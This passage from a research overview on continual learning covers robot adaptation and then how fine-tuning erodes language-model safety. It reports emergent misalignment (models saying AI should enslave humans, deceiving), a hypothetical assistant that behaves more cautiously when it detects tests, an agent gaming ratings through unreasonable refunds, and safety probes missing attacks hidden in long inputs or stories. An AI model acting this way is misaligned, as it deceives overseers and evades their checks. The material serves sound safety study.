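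Computing power is a further constraint. The researchers measured AdaJEPA's short update times on an H200, a data-centre processor, and a robot's own computer would probably be slower. Companies can instead run the model remotely. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence announced a service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune a model and control their robots from the company's servers. The robots then depend on a network connection, and any delay slows their reactions.

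A fleet can collect experience faster than a single robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their attempts to train one policy, which was then deployed on all of them. Performance on five real-world tasks generally improved with fleet size. But a correction for one robot's worn joint could be wrong for the others, and a faulty update would reach every robot at once. A fleet may therefore need both a shared policy and local corrections, much like the combination that worked best for Niu and colleagues.

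### Does robotics drive progress?

Robots face forgetting and distribution shift together, and some important ideas for addressing these problems come from the control of machines and other physical systems. Wang, Bounou and colleagues trace their ideas to adaptive control, including a 1979 system that updated its model of a process while controlling it. DAgger came from research on imitating experts, and robotics has developed it further. Self-distillation fine-tuning for language models has a similar structure to DAgger, since the student produces the outputs and a teacher provides the targets.

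Much of the recent influence has run from other areas of machine learning, including language modelling, to robotics. Google made RT-2 by training a language model to produce robot actions, and Lee (2026) calls it the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Jiang and colleagues say that researchers first demonstrated test-time training layers in language modelling. LEXP builds on methods that language agents use to learn from written reflections. Elastic weight consolidation also came from outside robotics.

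Robotics has mainly contributed methods for learning from a system's own mistakes and difficult tests of whether that learning works. The evidence does not support the claim that robotics drives the field as a whole.

### The case for simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects learning on deployed robots to play a much smaller part. He argues that robotics will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterward. Imitation alone left language models unreliable, and he considers it unworkable for people to correct a robot on every new task. He expects developers to recreate real situations in conventional simulators, train policies there and transfer them back to robots.

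Recent results support the first part of his argument. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's pretrained GR00T 2 model averaged 71% success on 50 tasks with one demonstration of each, and 95% with five. If a new task needs only five demonstrations, long practice on a real robot becomes harder to justify. Simulation also allows thousands of robots to practise at once. The company MicroAGI already uses simulation to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables.

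In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence disagree, describing real-world experience as essential for reinforcement learning. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own approach, since NVIDIA develops simulation software and Physical Intelligence sells access to models that customers adapt with their own data.

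The disagreement depends largely on how closely simulators can match the real world and how much human work real practice requires. PARTS needed less than half an hour of practice to learn to plug in a cable, but people still had to identify the difficult step and set up the training. Simulation could remove much of that work if its results transfer reliably to real robots. But a simulation cannot include every worn joint or rearranged kitchen, so even a robot trained mostly in simulation may need to adapt after deployment.

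## What later training does to safety behaviour and evaluations

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and follow other rules of conduct. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and its effects are not protected from later updates. Further training can therefore make a model stop refusing harmful requests, just as it can make the model forget English or arithmetic. This change is easy to miss, because someone who fine-tunes a model for customer service will usually test it only on customer service.

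### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

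The problem persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca examples for five passes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
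| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Training all the weights at these settings also ruined much of the model's general knowledge, so a careful developer would probably reject the result. The LoRA model in the last row is more worrying because it lost only three points on MMLU but fulfilled about seven times as many harmful requests as before.

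Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After training on 10,000 examples of refusals, the model fulfilled none of the harmful requests, but training it on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the share it fulfilled to 59.6%. With only 256 refusals beforehand, the share rose to 85.7%. A Qwen model of similar size gave similar results, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

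### Why refusals are easy to lose and restore

Conflicting gradients explain part of the loss of safety, but most of the damage remained when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure. The model with 256 refusals then fulfilled 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples did so after training on 5,000. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, in which a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it. According to Guo and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but its late layers no longer produce a refusal in response.

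One of their tests supports this account less than it seems to. They copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But the model computes its next token almost directly from that state, so the copy would restore most of the preference no matter where in the network the change began.

### Defences during fine-tuning

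The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the new data. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, which lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses rated most harmful from 31.8% to about 20–22%. That was still roughly four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Methods from continual learning can do much better. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were refusals, and the other half were helpful answers to harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on a new task, with several kinds of protection:

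- **Dark experience replay (DER)** stores safety prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible token. It adds a penalty to the loss, λ × ‖current scores − stored scores‖², so the model has to preserve its whole pattern of predictions on those prompts.
- **A-GEM** applies gradient projection with stored safety examples.
- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's internal representations of the new data.
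- **MagMax** merges the weight changes from safety training and fine-tuning, keeping the larger change for each weight.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled after harmless fine-tuning, and accuracy on the new task.

| Method | Maths, harmful | Maths, accuracy | Code, harmful | Code, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
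| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER needed only 250 stored examples for maths, 5% of the size of the new dataset. Elastic weight consolidation did badly, as in the earlier tests on language models and robots.

Replay can also make a model refuse too much. In a harder test, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After maths training on this mixture, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% without protection. But when the harmful share rose to a fifth, the LwF model fulfilled 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for DER.

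### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also cause bad behaviour on topics far from the one it covered, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) gives a fuller account.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some answers, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans. The share of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for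 weaker models. The fine-tuned models were also more likely to deceive.

The effect did not appear in two controls: training on secure code, and training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Other researchers have found internal features linked to a "toxic persona" that grow stronger during such training and then affect unrelated answers.

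A test of refusals would often miss broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, because these models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests, by contrast, did not become broadly misaligned.

Training on false information can have the same effect as training on flawed code. Betley and colleagues review studies in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or wrong answers about car maintenance made models misaligned, at rates of up to 40%. These datasets were mostly synthetic and consistently bad, so they provide little evidence about the effects of training on accurate new facts.

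*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model could cause misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Inspecting the data may therefore not be enough when a model learns from another model's outputs.

Stopping training early is not an easy way to avoid misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps and found that models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, while their coding skill was still improving. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that gave better alignment at a similar training loss. But they could use the model's internal activity before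 fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers, which might help testers decide what to test.

Harmless training data can prevent or reduce misalignment. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared, and later training on a few harmless examples notably reduced it. But recovery can be incomplete. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training lowered a response's misalignment score from 95 to 55 out of 100.

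### A tested model that keeps learning

All these changes came from separate training runs, after which a developer can test the new model before releasing it. A model that learns during deployment offers no such pause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets out the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Its weights then update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, the test results could expire in three ways:

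1. CodeBot learns about vulnerabilities from security researchers doing legitimate work, so it can give more dangerous help than the testers measured.
2. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason. CodeBot learns that giving in leads to satisfied users, and refuses less.
3. CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behaves more cautiously with them than with ordinary users.

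None of this requires an attacker. Later training also undermines documents and rules that refer to a fixed version of a model, since an audit or safety report would describe one that people no longer use.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the nearest evidence comes from models that train themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), two seven-billion-parameter models wrote coding problems and learned from solving them. The researchers tested the models' safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found that it declined gradually, although this kind of training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

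### Rollback, repeated tests and limits on change

A developer can save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each update and restore it if something goes wrong. This rollback recovers the old model exactly, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since and cannot undo harm that occurred before anyone noticed. Regular resets helped image classifiers in the RDumb experiments, but those experiments measured accuracy, not safety.

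Rollback depends on repeated testing, and small tests can miss small changes. If an update makes a model fulfil 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also makes test results less consistent.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns continually could also learn from the tests used to evaluate it. Developers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. They could also restrict learning to a private copy, which would replace the public one after passing its tests. Continual learning would then become a series of frequent releases, and users would get improvements after some delay.

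Another proposal is to limit how far a model may move from its tested state, or to keep its safety behaviour in a part of the model that deployment cannot change. LoRA partly tests the second idea because it leaves the original weights fixed, and Guo and colleagues' LoRA model still lost many of its refusals. A limit on average change could also fail, because that model's general knowledge hardly changed while its refusals collapsed. The limit would have to be based on a direct measure of safety behaviour.

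Testers might also check a model's internal mechanisms after each update, which could reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes. The methods for this are immature. Guo and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model still contained signals for refusal, but stronger signals for compliance outweighed them. A check that looked only for the refusal signals could therefore have passed a model that no longer refused.

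### Learning kept in readable memory

A system can learn by writing notes while its weights stay as they were when tested, though whether notes can replace weight updates is disputed. The notes can still make its behaviour less safe. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with 480 billion parameters collect strategies from ordinary software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its input. Telling it to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

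Memory can also cause sudden changes. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Tests every ten rounds detected the change only after it had happened.

After such a failure, removing all the notes returns the system to its tested state. Removing only the harmful ones would preserve more of what an agent has learned, but they may be hard to identify, because the coding agent's strategies came from ordinary work and each note may look harmless on its own.

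### Safety classifiers and long inputs

Many companies add a separate classifier to detect harmful requests, so that safety does not depend on refusals alone. These classifiers are also subject to distribution shift. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and cost far less to run than a second language model. They trained the probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attention probe, a common design, missed 10.0% of these requests in short inputs but 87.9% in very long ones.

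The attention probe computes a weighted average over all tokens, so a long text can dilute the evidence. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. They account for 84% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.5% in a prompt of a million tokens. The researchers' new design instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long inputs, where the attention probe had raised none.

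Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, and it missed 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. Neither approach handled every distribution shift. When another model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the new design missed 42% of them. If the language model itself kept learning, the internal activity that a probe reads would also change, so the probe would need retesting after each update.
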